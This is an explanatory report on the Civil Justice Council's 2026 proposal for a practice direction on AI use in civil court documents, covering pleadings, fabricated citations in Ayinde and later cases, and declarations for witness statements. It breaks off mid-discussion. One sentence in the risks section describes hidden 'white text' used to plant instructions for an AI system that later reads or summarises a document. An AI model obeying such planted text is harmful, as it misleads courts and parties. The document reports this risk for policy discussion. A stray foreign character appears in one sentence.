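# The proposed practice direction on AI in civil court documents in England and Wales

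## Civil court documents and how the proposal came about

On 29 October 2026 the Civil Justice Council (CJC), the statutory body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales, published its final report on the use of artificial intelligence in preparing court documents. Its main proposal is a new practice direction, a binding procedural text. Under it, witnesses of fact (who give evidence of what they know or saw) and experts (who give opinions) would make declarations to the court about AI. Lawyers would make no such declaration about their own pleadings and arguments, as Local Government Lawyer reported in *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (2026). The proposal is only a recommendation, because the CJC cannot make rules. It has asked the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which can, to introduce the practice direction.

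The Civil Procedure Rules (CPR) govern civil cases in the County Court, the High Court and the Civil Division of the Court of Appeal. A practice direction (PD) is a binding text that supplements those rules and ranks below them. PD 32, for instance, supplements Part 32, on evidence. Some practice directions apply only in certain courts. PD 57AC covers witness statements for trial in the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial and property disputes, and sets stricter requirements than the general rules for how lawyers prepare those statements.

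Guidance tells people how they ought to behave, but it is not a rule of procedure. Judges in England and Wales already had guidance on AI, most recently from October 2025, which covered, among other things, lawyers and unrepresented people who use chatbots. The Civil Justice Council's interim report of February 2026, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, quoted this guidance at some length, then asked whether it was enough or whether civil cases needed rules, a term the report used to include practice directions.

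### Four kinds of document

The working group used "court document" to mean a document that somebody creates to give to the court. This excludes the emails, contracts and accounts that existed before anyone sued, which the parties show each other during disclosure. The group sorted court documents into four kinds. They differ in who writes them, who signs them and whether they carry a statement of truth, which is a signed confirmation that the contents are believed to be true. Anyone who signs a statement of truth without honestly believing the contents risks proceedings for contempt of court.

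| Document | What it does | Who writes it | Who signs it | Statement of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of case, or pleading | Sets out a claim, a defence or grounds of appeal | A legal representative, where the party has one | Usually the legal representative; the party may sign the statement of truth | Yes |
| Skeleton argument and other advocacy documents | Outlines the legal argument for a hearing; the group also put chronologies, lists of issues and case summaries here | A legal representative | It goes to court in the legal representative's name | No |
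| Witness statement | Gives a witness's evidence in writing | Usually a solicitor, from the witness's account | The witness | Yes |
| Expert report | Gives an expert's opinion | The expert | The expert | Yes, in a special form that PD 35 lays down |

A legal representative here is a solicitor, barrister or other regulated lawyer acting for a party. A party without one is called a litigant in person, and writes and signs all their court documents themselves.

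The person who drafts a civil court document is not always the person responsible for its content. A lawyer writes a skeleton argument as advocacy, presents it in their own name and answers to a professional regulator for what it contains. Lawyers usually work on witness statements too, but the words are supposed to be the witness's. An AI tool that rewords a paragraph of a witness statement may therefore change the evidence, rather than just a lawyer's prose as it would in a skeleton argument. Much of the scheme the CJC later proposed follows from this difference.

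The categories overlap. A lawyer writes the statement of case, but it asserts facts that only the client may know, so the client may be the one who vouches for them. Some witness statements are the lawyer's own, since a solicitor may give their own statement at an interim stage, before trial. The working group treated statements for trial and statements for other hearings as separate problems. Many experts answer to a professional body, as lawyers do, but they give the court evidence rather than argument, and the CPR place distinct duties on them.

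### What AI does in drafting, and what can go wrong

The working group focused mainly on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or video in response to a user's instructions. When used for drafting, these systems can summarise background material, put events in date order, produce appendices or write the document itself. At least one firm in England and Wales, Garfield Law, uses an AI platform to produce simple court documents, including particulars of claim (the document setting out the claimant's case). According to the interim report, the Solicitors Regulation Authority regulates the firm, human lawyers oversee all the documents, and named solicitors remain accountable.

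The group contrasted this with what it called administrative uses: correcting spelling or grammar, transcribing speech, formatting, and making documents accessible to disabled people. These uses do not generate substantive content, meaning that they don't change what the document says. The distinction is harder to apply to legal research software, whose results may end up in a skeleton argument, and members of the group disagreed about it. They also expected that it would soon be difficult to tell when and how somebody had used AI, as it became part of ordinary legal software. The declarations in the final report still depend on whether AI has "generated or influenced" substantive content.

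Hallucination is the best known of the risks the group described. A language model writes by choosing likely continuations of the preceding text, based on patterns in its training material. Legal citations follow a very regular pattern of two parties, a year, a court and a number, so a model can produce a correctly formatted citation that matches no real case. It can also invent legislation, articles and quotations. A lawyer who relies on such material in court already breaches professional duties, as the High Court made clear in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* in 2025.

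Bias from a model's training data is harder to catch than an invented case, which anyone can expose by trying to look it up. A lawyer may include biased material in a court document without noticing, despite having a professional duty not to discriminate unlawfully.

The group's other worries were about tampering. AI systems are increasingly able to generate realistic text, images and video, including deepfakes, and to alter metadata, the information stored with a file, such as when it was made. The group cited *Crypto Open Patent Alliance v Wright* (2024), in which the High Court found that Craig Wright, who claimed to have invented bitcoin, had relied on forged documents. It also described "white text", words hidden in a document that a computer can read but a person cannot see. Somebody could use it to plant an instruction for an AI system that will later search or summarise the document.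 Even when it is not used this way, hidden text can leave people unsure whether a document has been altered, and when.

The group did not try to measure the problems in this short list. It cited court cases for hallucination and forgery but none for bias or white text, so the list is better evidence of what concerned the group than of how often these problems occur. The list also omits the risk that a tool will reword a witness's account while tidying it up, which the group discussed separately under witness statements.

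### The working group and its remit

The Civil Justice Council (CJC) is an advisory public body established under the Civil Procedure Act 1997, according to the law firm Spencer West's *AI in the Courtroom* (2026). It advises the Lord Chancellor (the government minister responsible for the courts), the judiciary and the rule committee, according to *Consultation opens over AI use in English litigation* by Pinsent Masons, another law firm. Its functions include keeping the civil justice system under review and considering how to make it more accessible, fair and efficient. At its annual strategy meeting in January 2025, the CJC agreed to set up a working group on lawyers' use of AI in court documents, according to its web page *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. The legal press reported the news around the start of June that year. Lord Justice Birss had hinted at it on a conference panel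 the week before, according to *UK's Civil Justice Council establishes artificial intelligence-focused working group* (So, 2025).

Sir Colin Birss, then Deputy Head of Civil Justice, chaired the group, with Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, as deputy. Four members came from the CJC: John Cuss, a solicitor; John Sorabji, a barrister; Professor Sue Prince, the lay representative; and Dan Hoadley, who covers digital technology. Shobana Iyer represented the Bar Council and Lisa McClory the Law Society, the professional bodies for barristers and solicitors. The interim report's list of members omits Hoadley. Birss had become Chancellor of the High Court by the time of the interim report, and Legal Futures was describing him as the incoming Master of the Rolls by the end of October 2026 (*Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, 2026). The present Master of the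 Rolls, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the CJC.

The working group's original remit was fairly narrow: to consider whether rules are needed to govern legal representatives' use of AI in preparing court documents, including pleadings, witness statements and expert reports. It covered expert reports only where lawyers were involved in preparing them, not where an expert used AI without a lawyer's involvement. The group asked for and obtained an extension to cover experts themselves. Without that change, the proposed declaration for experts would have fallen outside its remit.

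The group did not consider administrative uses of AI or its use by judges, which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* addresses separately. It also excluded the use of AI to deliberately put false evidence before a court. Although the group described forgery and deepfakes among the risks, its proposals are meant for people who use AI in good faith or carelessly.

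Litigants in person are the largest omission. The group's approach to lawyers relies on professional regulation, and people who represent themselves have no regulator. The group also did not want to discourage them from using AI, which may help those who cannot afford a lawyer bring or defend a claim. It thought they would inevitably use AI, many without appreciating the risks, and suggested in the interim report that the CJC might want a further report on the subject. In the final report, it recommended that work on guidance for them begin urgently.

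The remit also covered only civil justice, so nothing in the CJC's proposal would apply in the criminal courts. In June 2026 the criminal division of the Court of Appeal decided a case in which a complainant in a rape trial had used AI to prepare for cross-examination. One of the judges referred to the CJC's consultation and suggested that the police, the prosecution service and the committee for criminal procedure rules might consider the same question for the criminal courts (Legal Futures, *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI*, 2026).

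### From consultation to final report

The group published its interim report on 17 February 2026 and opened a consultation the same day. People had eight weeks to reply, until midnight on 14 April, and could answer as few of the questions as they liked. The Civil Justice Council's *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents Consultation* (2026) contains 18 questions, although the numbering runs to 19 because number 4 is only a heading. Seven concern witness statements, including translated ones. There are two each on statements of case and skeleton arguments, and one each on expert reports and disclosure. The rest cover the scope of the work and general matters, such as whether the term "artificial intelligence" is clear enough to put into a rule.

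A summary of the outcome followed in the summer. The law firm Reed Smith, in *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*, dates it to 30 June 2026, while Local Government Lawyer places publication in July. The summary was a progress report. The group had not yet settled its position on witness statements and planned more research on them before drafting recommendations for the CJC, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*.

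The final report came out on 29 October, about 21 months after the CJC decided to look into the subject and just over six months after the consultation closed. Birss wrote in the foreword that the group had considered all the responses carefully (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*). The report makes 15 recommendations for different bodies. The practice direction is a matter for the rule committee. Guidance and training for lawyers would fall to their regulators, which, according to Legal Futures, should explore issuing joint guidance. The work on litigants in person would go back to the CJC, together with the rule committee.

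## What lawyers would have to do for pleadings and arguments

A lawyer who uses AI to draft a pleading or skeleton argument would have little new to do under the Civil Justice Council's proposal. They would have to put their name to the document, check it and take responsibility for it, as they must already. The practice direction would set out these existing duties in one binding text and explain what can happen to lawyers who break them.

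### A functional, risk-based approach

The working group wants the practice direction to "adopt a functional, risk-based approach to AI use" (final report, quoted in Legal Futures). A functional rule depends on what a tool did to a document, regardless of the kind of tool. A risk-based rule is stricter where a mistake could do more harm. According to Local Government Lawyer, the rules would focus on whether AI has generated or influenced a document's substantive content, and on the risk this poses to the integrity of the proceedings.

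In February the group had instead separated administrative uses of AI from those that generate substantive content, but a single program often does both. Birmingham Law Society's *Response to consultation on The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) supported the split as a starting point but noted that some tools begin with an administrative function and then suggest wording or produce summaries that affect the substance.

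Suppose that a solicitor records a meeting with a client who wants to sue a builder. Software transcribes the conversation, which is an administrative use, and adds a short summary. The client said that the builder "would try to have it done by June", but the summary says "the builder agreed to complete by June", and the solicitor copies that line into the particulars of claim. The claim now alleges a contractual deadline that the client never described. It is hard to say which side of the February line this use falls on, because the software produced both a transcript and new text at the press of one button. Under a functional test, the error would matter whatever the use is called, because the case may depend on that allegation. The same software could summarise undisputed letters for an agreed chronology without doing any harm.

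Many uses of AI fall between the two categories. Emilie Jones, a litigation specialist at Pinsent Masons, placed research, summarising and rephrasing there, and the working group accepted that the right distinctions vary with context.

The functional test is less predictable, however. A lawyer knows beforehand whether they are using a spell-checker, but can only find out whether a tool has changed the meaning of a passage by comparing the result with the original. The Birmingham committee's version of the test would cover any use that changes the meaning, the evidence, the legal reasoning or how the document presents its material, if the change "matters to the court". Nearly anything could count as presentation. This vagueness would be a problem for witnesses and experts, who would have to sign declarations that depend on the test. It matters much less for pleadings and skeleton arguments,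 because the lawyer is responsible for every sentence, including any written by AI.

### A name on the document, and no declaration

The working group's position on lawyers' own documents changed little between its interim report in February and its final report in October. The interim report proposed no further rules for statements of case, skeleton arguments or other advocacy documents, provided that each names the legal representative who takes professional responsibility for it. The final report concluded that regulation should start with lawyers and their professional regulators. It recommended no general duty to declare AI use in these documents or to name the tools.

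Under the proposal, Garfield Law, whose AI platform produces particulars of claim, could serve a document written almost entirely by software without telling the court or the other side. A solicitor would still have to take responsibility for the document, which the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) already requires at Garfield, according to the Civil Justice Council. The working group would in effect treat every other firm the same way.

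The group changed its mind somewhat about permission. In February it thought that a rule allowing parties to apply for permission to use AI "may assist", though parties could already apply without one. The Birmingham committee liked the idea of a general power that judges could use in unusual or technically complex cases. The Bar Council, in its response of April 2026, thought the question could not be answered in the abstract. Carolino reported that the group ultimately did not recommend making parties apply for permission. Lawyers now use these tools so routinely that such a requirement would have filled judges' lists with permission hearings.

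The case for naming the tool was stronger. The group acknowledged in February that the name might show whether the lawyer had relied on a recognised and trusted model. It also worried that readers would take the name as a sign that responsibility had passed from the lawyer to the tool. The Birmingham committee thought that tool names would add little to pleadings and advocacy documents. The Bar Council disagreed in part, arguing that if a court demands a statement about AI because AI may have made a document less reliable, the court needs to know which product the lawyer used. It made an exception for skeleton arguments in which a lawyer certifies that they have checked the output. This seems right, because the check then matters more than the product.

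### The duties and sanctions that already exist

The practice direction would "consolidate and clarify" the court's existing approach to accuracy, verification and responsibility, and give guidance on the sanctions for misuse. Nobody has published a draft. The material the rule committee would have to consolidate is already public, but lawyers have to look for it in several places.

The Bar Standards Board's conduct rules and the SRA's code for solicitors require lawyers to act with honesty and integrity, not to mislead the court and to advance only properly arguable points. The Bar Council explained that a barrister's statement of case must therefore be accurate and have a proper basis in evidence and law, whatever tools were used to prepare it. The barrister must verify the work whether they wrote it, a colleague wrote it or a research database supplied it.

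The judiciary's October 2025 guidance, written for judges, applies these duties to AI. It repeats that lawyers are responsible for what they put before the court, and says they need not mention that they用 AI if they use it responsibly, although this "is dependent upon context". Until the profession knows the technology better, judges may sometimes need to remind individual lawyers of their obligations and ask them to confirm that they have independently checked any research or citations from a chatbot. So a judge can already ask in a particular case for the assurance that a declaration would give in every case.

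The sanctions come from case law. The interim report lists those in the High Court's 2025 judgment in *Ayinde*, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Sanction | What it means |
|---|---|
| Public admonition | The judge criticises the lawyer openly |
| Costs order | One side pays some or all of the other's legal costs |
| Wasted costs order | The lawyer personally pays for costs that their improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused |
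| Striking out | The court ends all or part of the case |
| Referral to a regulator | The SRA or the Bar Standards Board considers disciplinary action |
| Contempt proceedings | The court can fine or imprison the lawyer |
| Referral to the police | The lawyer may face a criminal investigation |

Striking out harms the client, who may know nothing about how the lawyer did the research, and an ordinary costs order can do the same. A wasted costs order or a referral puts the consequences on the person who failed to check.

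### Ayinde v Haringey and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank

The leading judgment, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), deals with two unconnected cases in which lawyers had relied on precedents that did not exist. Both came to a Divisional Court, a High Court panel of more than one judge, under the Hamid jurisdiction, named after a 2012 immigration case. The judgment traces this jurisdiction to the court's inherent power to regulate its own procedures and enforce lawyers' duties to it. Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division, and Mr Justice Johnson heard the cases on 23 May 2025 and gave judgment on 6 June.

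Haringey Law Centre acted for Mr Ayinde in his judicial review claim against Haringey council. A pupil (trainee) barrister drafted the grounds. According to Hausfeld's *Fake it ‘til you… get referred to the SRA*, they misstated the effect of a section of the Housing Act 1996 and cited five fictitious authorities. The council's solicitor raised both problems before the hearing, but Mr Ayinde's lawyers dismissed them as "cosmetic errors". The council then applied for a wasted costs order. In April 2025 Mr Justice Ritchie found the behaviour of the barrister and the law centre "improper and unreasonable and negligent".

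The barrister denied using generative AI to prepare the document. Law360's *England and Wales High Court rebukes lawyers for non-existent AI-generated authorities* (2025) reports that she also accepted that the citations might have come from the AI-generated summaries that accompany Google or Safari search results. People who read such a summary may not think they are using AI.

In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank and a related company. He and his solicitor had both made witness statements, which relied on 45 legal authorities in total. Mrs Justice Dias found that 18 did not exist and that many of the others were irrelevant, misquoted or did not support the point, according to *AI fabricated citations and the legal profession*, a commentary from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL). Al-Haroun, rather than his solicitor, had done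 the legal research, using AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources, and the solicitor had used it without checking. Both apologised, and the solicitor referred himself to the SRA.

The Divisional Court decided not to start contempt proceedings against the barrister or the solicitor. It referred both to their regulators, though each had already gone to the regulator voluntarily, and asked the Bar Standards Board to consider possible failings at the barrister's chambers. It cleared the law centre's paralegal of any fault. Legal Futures' *Court issues stark warning to lawyers over AI-generated fake cases* reported Dame Victoria's warning that the decision on contempt was not a precedent and that lawyers who neglect these duties "risk severe sanction".

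According to the New Law Journal (2025), the judges also said that heads of chambers and partners in law firms must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure that everyone understands their duties when using AI. The court expects to ask in future cases whether they have done so. The law centre's chief executive had already introduced a rule that staff must check every citation that any barrister supplies.

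### False citations in 2026

Similar cases continued after this warning. In *PSA v NMC and Tchampet* [2026] EWHC 141, a case involving the Nursing and Midwifery Council, a representative used AI for part of his written submissions. Of the three authorities he relied on, two did not contain the words he attributed to them, and none supported his argument. When this was pointed out at the hearing, he admitted it at once and promised to check his references personally in future. The law firm Kingsley Napley explained that the court could not refer him to a regulator because he was a former solicitor who had already been struck off. The working group's scheme depends on professional regulation and has nothing equivalent for unregulated representatives.

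Judge Lindsley of the Upper Tribunal (2026), which has its own version of the Hamid jurisdiction, said that a solicitor who delegates work to a colleague remains responsible for supervising it and for its accuracy (quoted in Law Society Gazette Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations*). The tribunal also said that a lawyer who uploads confidential documents to a tool such as ChatGPT puts them in the public domain, breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege, the protection for communications between lawyer and client. It called ChatGPT "open-source", apparently meaning open to the public. It said that such an upload might justify a referral to the SRA and that the lawyer should in any event go to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. The Civil Procedure Rules do not govern the Upper Tribunal, so the practice direction would not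 apply there, but the professional duties are the same.

The High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026) may be the most telling decision of the year. Judge Mullen gave it on 22 May in an insolvency case. The firm in difficulty was Pinsent Masons, a large commercial practice with far more resources than a law centre, and it had its own King's Counsel at the hearing. According to SCC Online's *Verify Before You File* (2026), the judge indicated that if the firm had clearly explained the true position and properly apologised, he might have treated the matter as a regrettable error that had caused no real harm, and only made sure that the firm bore the related costs. He also held that lawyers cannot delegate legal research or reasoning to AI. They may use it as a starting point, but even junior lawyers must do the proper research and thinking themselves.

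Lawyers can also do harm through documents that don't bear their names. In *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd* the High Court found bogus authorities in an applicant's documents, at least one of them "falsely created by AI", and signs of undisclosed help from someone else. In its note *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*, the law firm CMS interpreted the judgment as a warning that any lawyer connected with such material risks a misconduct referral or even contempt proceedings, whether or not they were paid or credited. A rule that applies only to the lawyer named on a document does not cover an unnamed lawyer who helped write it, though the court can still use its other powers against them.

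### Should every document carry a declaration?

The main alternative to the group's approach was to require lawyers to declare any use of AI in preparing a document for the court. The group consulted on this option for statements of case and advocacy documents. Some courts in the United States and Australia already have such rules.

The best argument for a declaration is that the present system catches false citations late, and often at the other side's expense. In *Ayinde*, the council's solicitor spotted them, and the claimant's lawyers dismissed the warning. With a declaration, judges and opponents would know which documents to check with particular care. The working group thought a declaration by people without lawyers would "at least alert the court" to possible errors, though they might ignore the requirement. A declaration might also make lawyers check before they sign. Even the Bar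 Council, which opposed a declaration, doubted whether the courts could have confidence in lawyers' understanding of AI, so it thought the subject needed at least some rules, practice directions or guidance.

The Law Society, which represents the solicitors who would have to make many of these declarations, also called for clear rules on AI in court documents on 12 May 2026, including new requirements to state when lawyers have used it, the Law Gazette reported. Its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, said that other countries were acting and that there was "no reason why we shouldn't too", according to the New Law Journal's *Guarding courts from the hazards of AI*. The Law Society wanted "straightforward and pragmatic obligations" to declare use or non-use in prescribed circumstances, rather than on every document, according to Carey, in *Law Society supports disclosure obligations for AI use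 in court documents*. It preferred to introduce them gradually, with guidance and training in place, rather than change the Civil Procedure Rules immediately. It also warned that new requirements would not be enough on their own, as Sareen (2026) reported in *Law Society Says AI Court Guidance Lags Behind Rising Use*.

The working group objected that any duty to declare AI use raises the question of which uses count, which gets harder to answer as AI becomes part of ordinary legal software. It also feared that a statement that went beyond accepting responsibility would lead to more questions for the court and more delay. The Birmingham committee expected side disputes about how much technological help a lawyer has to mention. The Bar Council saw no principled basis for a special duty to declare AI-assisted research, because barristers have never had to tell the court that they used research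 databases such as Westlaw and Practical Law, which increasingly contain AI features themselves. It accepted that some AI tools can invent authorities, whereas a conventional database only retrieves them, but it said that barristers must check their sources anyway.

A simple declaration of AI use does badly when tested against *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. The barrister in *Ayinde* denied using generative AI, and if the citations came from a search engine's summary, she might have signed a declaration of non-use in good faith. The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* relied on his client's research, so he could perhaps have said that he had not used AI himself. In both cases, it would have been more useful to ask whether anybody had looked up the authorities.

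A lawyer could certify exactly that. The Bar Council proposed a version of this as its fallback for skeleton arguments, in case the CJC insisted on a declaration. The lawyer would state that, so far as they had used AI, they had checked that the references exist, are accurate and are relevant. The Bar Council took the idea from New South Wales. For statements of case, its fallback was a declaration limited to AI that generates text setting out evidence or assertions of fact.

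The group's objections are much weaker against a certificate of checking than against a declaration of AI use. If the certificate covered all citations and did not mention AI, nobody would have to define AI or decide whether Westlaw counts as AI. The Bar Council observed that such a statement only sets out what practitioners must already do. This makes the certificate redundant in theory, but it also means careful lawyers would have very little extra work. A lawyer who signed one without checking would find it hard to explain the mistake as an oversight.

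It still might not achieve much. Firms would put the wording into their templates, and lawyers would sign it routinely. The false authorities in *Al-Haroun* were in witness statements, which already require a signed statement of truth, but the solicitor still did not check them. The comparison isn't exact, because a statement of truth concerns facts rather than case law, but the case suggests that signing a document does not reliably make people check it.

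The consultation supported the group's position. In its summer update, the group reported that existing professional frameworks were "sufficient" for pleadings, skeleton arguments and similar documents, in a passage quoted by Local Government Lawyer. Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026) described a strong consensus against extra requirements. Weightmans is a law firm that responded to the consultation, and it was writing for insurers, for whom it called the result welcome. Lawyers have an interest in avoiding another formality, so their agreement is better evidence that a declaration would be inconvenient than that it would be useless. The Law Society's position carries some extra weight because it was asking for new obligations on its own members.

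### Would restating the duties change what lawyers do?

Lawyers have already had plenty of reminders. The Bar Council first issued guidance on generative AI in January 2024 and updated it in November 2025. The Divisional Court warned lawyers in June 2025, the judiciary revised its guidance that October, and the SRA published compliance tips in February 2026. *Cork v Smith* has a 2026 case number, so the problem there probably arose after most of these reminders. Lawyers at the firm involved had also commented publicly on the CJC's consultation. Reminders are evidently not enough to stop the problem, but it is harder to say whether they have reduced it. Lawyers' use of AI has been growing, nobody has a reliable figure for how many documents contain false citations, and the reported cases include only those in which somebody noticed the false citations.

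Unlike these reminders, a practice direction would bind the parties and their lawyers, and it would sit among the procedural rules that litigators already consult. It could also be more specific than the professional codes. The Birmingham committee suggested guidance telling lawyers to verify independently all authorities, quotations, references and propositions before they file or rely on a document. That breadth matters because a lawyer who only confirmed that a case exists could still miss false quotations like those in *PSA v NMC*. Guidance on sanctions could explain the value of an early and candid admission, which *Cork v Smith* illustrates. Whether the practice direction would do any of this depends on the drafting. If it only repeated that lawyers are responsible for their documents, it would add little to what the High Court said in 2025.

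The group left much of the practical work to the regulators. It recommended that they, including the Legal Services Board, which oversees the individual legal regulators, "should explore the possibility" of joint guidance. A regulator could do that and still decide against issuing any. The group also recommended that they make sure professional training, including any compulsory ethics training they introduce in future, covers responsible AI use. Regulators already had separate projects under way when the group was consulting. The Bar Council said in April that the Bar Standards Board was aiming to provide specific rules on barristers' use of AI tools, and the Law Gazette understood in May that the SRA was preparing clearer rules for later in the year.

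Training may do more than rules or guidance for a lawyer who doesn't realise that a search engine's summary is AI output. Solicitors and barristers, however, often work on the same document under different codes, as they did in *Ayinde*, where a barrister drafted the grounds and the law centre acted for the client. Each can easily assume that the other has checked the citations. The law centre addressed this problem in its own work with its new rule, and joint guidance could address it for both professions by specifying who must check the citations or requiring both to do so.

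## The declaration for witnesses of fact

The Civil Justice Council would ask more of witnesses than of lawyers. Under its proposal, a witness of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statement. Courts already expect a witness statement to be in the witness's own words, and the working group wants the declaration to protect that rule. The word "influenced" is a problem because it could cover anything from a grammar correction to a conversation with a chatbot months earlier.

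### The existing rules on witness statements

PD 32, which applies in the civil courts generally, requires a witness statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable (paragraph 18). A solicitor usually interviews the witness, writes up the answers and sends back a draft for the witness to correct and sign. The working group accepted in February that a lawyer who transcribes what the witness said complies with PD 32. But according to the Civil Justice Council, nothing in PD 32 covers a lawyer who leaves the transcribing to software, and no general rule requires the lawyer to check the result.

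The 2025 edition of the *White Book*, a commentary on the CPR that civil judges and litigators use constantly, identified no specific guidance on using generative AI for witness statements. It said that the emphasis on the witness's own words and personal knowledge "generally appears to preclude" using AI to draft them. This view does not have the force of law, and the word "appears" leaves it open to argument.

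The stricter PD 57AC, for trials in the Business and Property Courts, is meant to stop lawyers from shaping the evidence. The lawyer who interviews the witness should avoid leading questions, which suggest their own answers. The lawyer may take "primary responsibility for drafting", but the content should come only from the notes or record of the interview. Witnesses must list the documents they looked at and, on important points, state how well they remember events and whether documents have refreshed their memory. The lawyer then signs a certificate that the statement complies with the practice direction.

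Even these detailed rules are hard to apply to AI. Somebody had suggested to the working group that a lawyer who used AI merely to help transcribe an interview might breach PD 57AC. The group thought that using AI to express what the witness had said better would probably go beyond what PD 57AC permits, though it acknowledged that lawyers might make the same improvements by hand.

Lawyers were rewriting witnesses' statements long before chatbots existed. In *JD Wetherspoon plc v Harris* (2013), Mr Justice Briggs complained that witness statements were being used for argument and commentary, and found that the one before him was in those respects an abuse. Dolan and Hill (2026), two barristers who recall the case in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, say that no rule requires witnesses to type their own statements, and that a lawyer may properly read a draft for completeness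 and suggest relevant topics that the witness has left out. A statement can therefore be in the witness's "own words" even if a lawyer has helped with it.

### From the interim proposal to the final recommendation

In February the working group proposed a declaration for witness statements, but a rather different one from the declaration it recommended in October.

| | Interim proposal, February 2026 | Final recommendation, October 2026 |
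|---|---|---|
| Who makes the declaration | The lawyer who helped prepare the statement | The witness |
| Which statements need one | Statements for trial | Statements by witnesses of fact, with no limit to trial in press accounts |
| What the person declares | That AI did not generate the content, "including by way of altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence | That no AI tool "generated or influenced" the substantive content |
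| Lawyers' own statements | No separate rule | No declaration, unless the lawyer gives evidence as a witness of fact |

The change of signatory may matter most. The February proposal built on the lawyer's certificate in PD 57AC. The group thought that extending all of PD 57AC to every civil court was outside its remit, but it wanted to extend the certificate, so that a lawyer in an ordinary County Court claim would also have to vouch that AI had not been used. By October it had decided that the witness should make the declaration instead. This makes sense if the aim is to remind witnesses that the evidence is theirs. It also covers the witness who rewrites a draft with ChatGPT at home, which a solicitor might never hear about. But a witness knows just as little about the software the solicitor's firm uses.

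The declaration's scope also seems to have grown. In February the group saw no relevant difference between pleadings and witness statements for pre-trial hearings, so it proposed that naming the responsible lawyer should be enough for both. Legal Futures and Carolino describe the final recommendation as applying to witnesses of fact, and neither mentions an exception for pre-trial hearings. If the practice direction follows that description, a shopkeeper seeking an urgent injunction against a former business partner would have to make the declaration in the statement supporting the application.

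The October wording is narrower than February's in one way and wider in another. Using AI to rephrase a sentence without changing its meaning would have broken the February rule, because "rephrasing" was on the list. It might not break the October rule, which covers only the substantive content. The group stressed that its focus was on "the result of such use, not on the use itself", as Legal Futures reported, and Carolino added that the declaration would not rule out any particular tool. The October wording is wider because the February list was about what AI did to the witness's evidence during drafting, whereas AI could "influence" a statement much earlier, by affecting what the witness believes happened.

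A solicitor's own statement, typically in support of an application about procedure, would need no declaration unless the solicitor gave it as a witness of fact. A solicitor who explains why the parties need more time to exchange documents is acting as a lawyer, while one who describes handing a claim form to the defendant is acting as a witness. Those cases are clear, but many statements mix the two roles. Before trial, a solicitor may also pass on what a client has told them, so a client's account could reach the judge without a declaration about AI. Unless the practice direction deals with this, parties could avoid the declaration by having their solicitors sign the statements.

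### Are the existing safeguards enough?

The group found witness statements the hardest part of its remit. Local Government Lawyer reported that some respondents to the consultation feared AI tools might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence". It also reported that in the summer the group was still exploring whether any requirement to tell the court about AI use in these statements would "enhance, rather than complicate, the administration of justice".

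There is a reasonable case for making no new rule. Every witness already signs a statement of truth, and the other side can cross-examine them at trial. If AI has introduced an exaggeration into the statement, a competent barrister should be able to expose it, and the witness has risked contempt proceedings by signing.

But these safeguards have limits. A witness may honestly sign a statement of truth for a sentence that they believe but would never have written. Cross-examination comes only at trial, and most civil cases settle or end before then. Judges usually decide pre-trial applications on the written statements alone.

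Memory is the larger problem. In *R v Momodou and Limani* (2005), the leading criminal case on coaching witnesses, Lord Justice Judge explained that even an honest witness may, perhaps unconsciously, change the emphasis of their evidence to fit what they believe is a more accurate or better remembered version. A witness who has read a confident, well-organised account of their own experience several times may no longer be able to tell a cross-examiner which parts they originally remembered. Cross-examination is much better at exposing witnesses who know they are exaggerating than at recovering the hesitant account an honest witness would have given before the redrafting.

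This argument applies to an overenthusiastic solicitor as much as to a chatbot. Outside PD 57AC, a solicitor who removes a witness's doubts from a statement breaches PD 32 but certifies nothing. Under the proposal, if AI made the same change, a formal declaration would be false. One possible justification for the difference is that a solicitor has professional duties and can explain what they changed and why. Another is that AI makes rewriting almost free, so witnesses who would never have paid a lawyer for repeated redrafting can now do it themselves in seconds. Neither point makes the solicitor's rewriting harmless, and the declaration would not cover it.

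### Five tests of the word "influenced"

In November 2026, lawyers complained in Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* that it was unclear what counted as "influencing" evidence, and that even routine preparation and research might count. The five examples below are hypothetical and do not come from the working group.

A solicitor may record an interview and use software to turn the recording into text. The group thought in February that automatic transcription was unobjectionable, and an accurate transcript leaves the witness's words unchanged. But if the software transcribes "I didn't see him leave" as "I did see him leave" and nobody notices, AI has changed the evidence and the witness unknowingly makes a false declaration. Such errors are a concern in the family courts, which have their own procedural rules. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk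 from AI transcription tools"*, reported a warning that social workers' use of these tools was "impacting the integrity of written documents". A witness could safely make the declaration about a transcript only after somebody had checked it, ideally against the recording.

In the next example, the solicitor gives the interview notes to an AI system and asks it to draft the statement. The group almost certainly meant the declaration to rule this out. It wrote in February that it was difficult to see how AI could be involved in preparing the substantive text of a trial statement, beyond transcribing. Yet the solicitor could argue that the AI generated only the wording, because every fact came from the notes, and PD 57AC lets a lawyer draft from notes in this way. That argument was weaker under the February wording, because a draft of this kind rephrases the witness throughout. Under the October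 wording, the answer depends on whether "substantive content" includes the witness's way of telling the story. It probably should, because the group's stated purpose was to ensure that witnesses give evidence in their own words.

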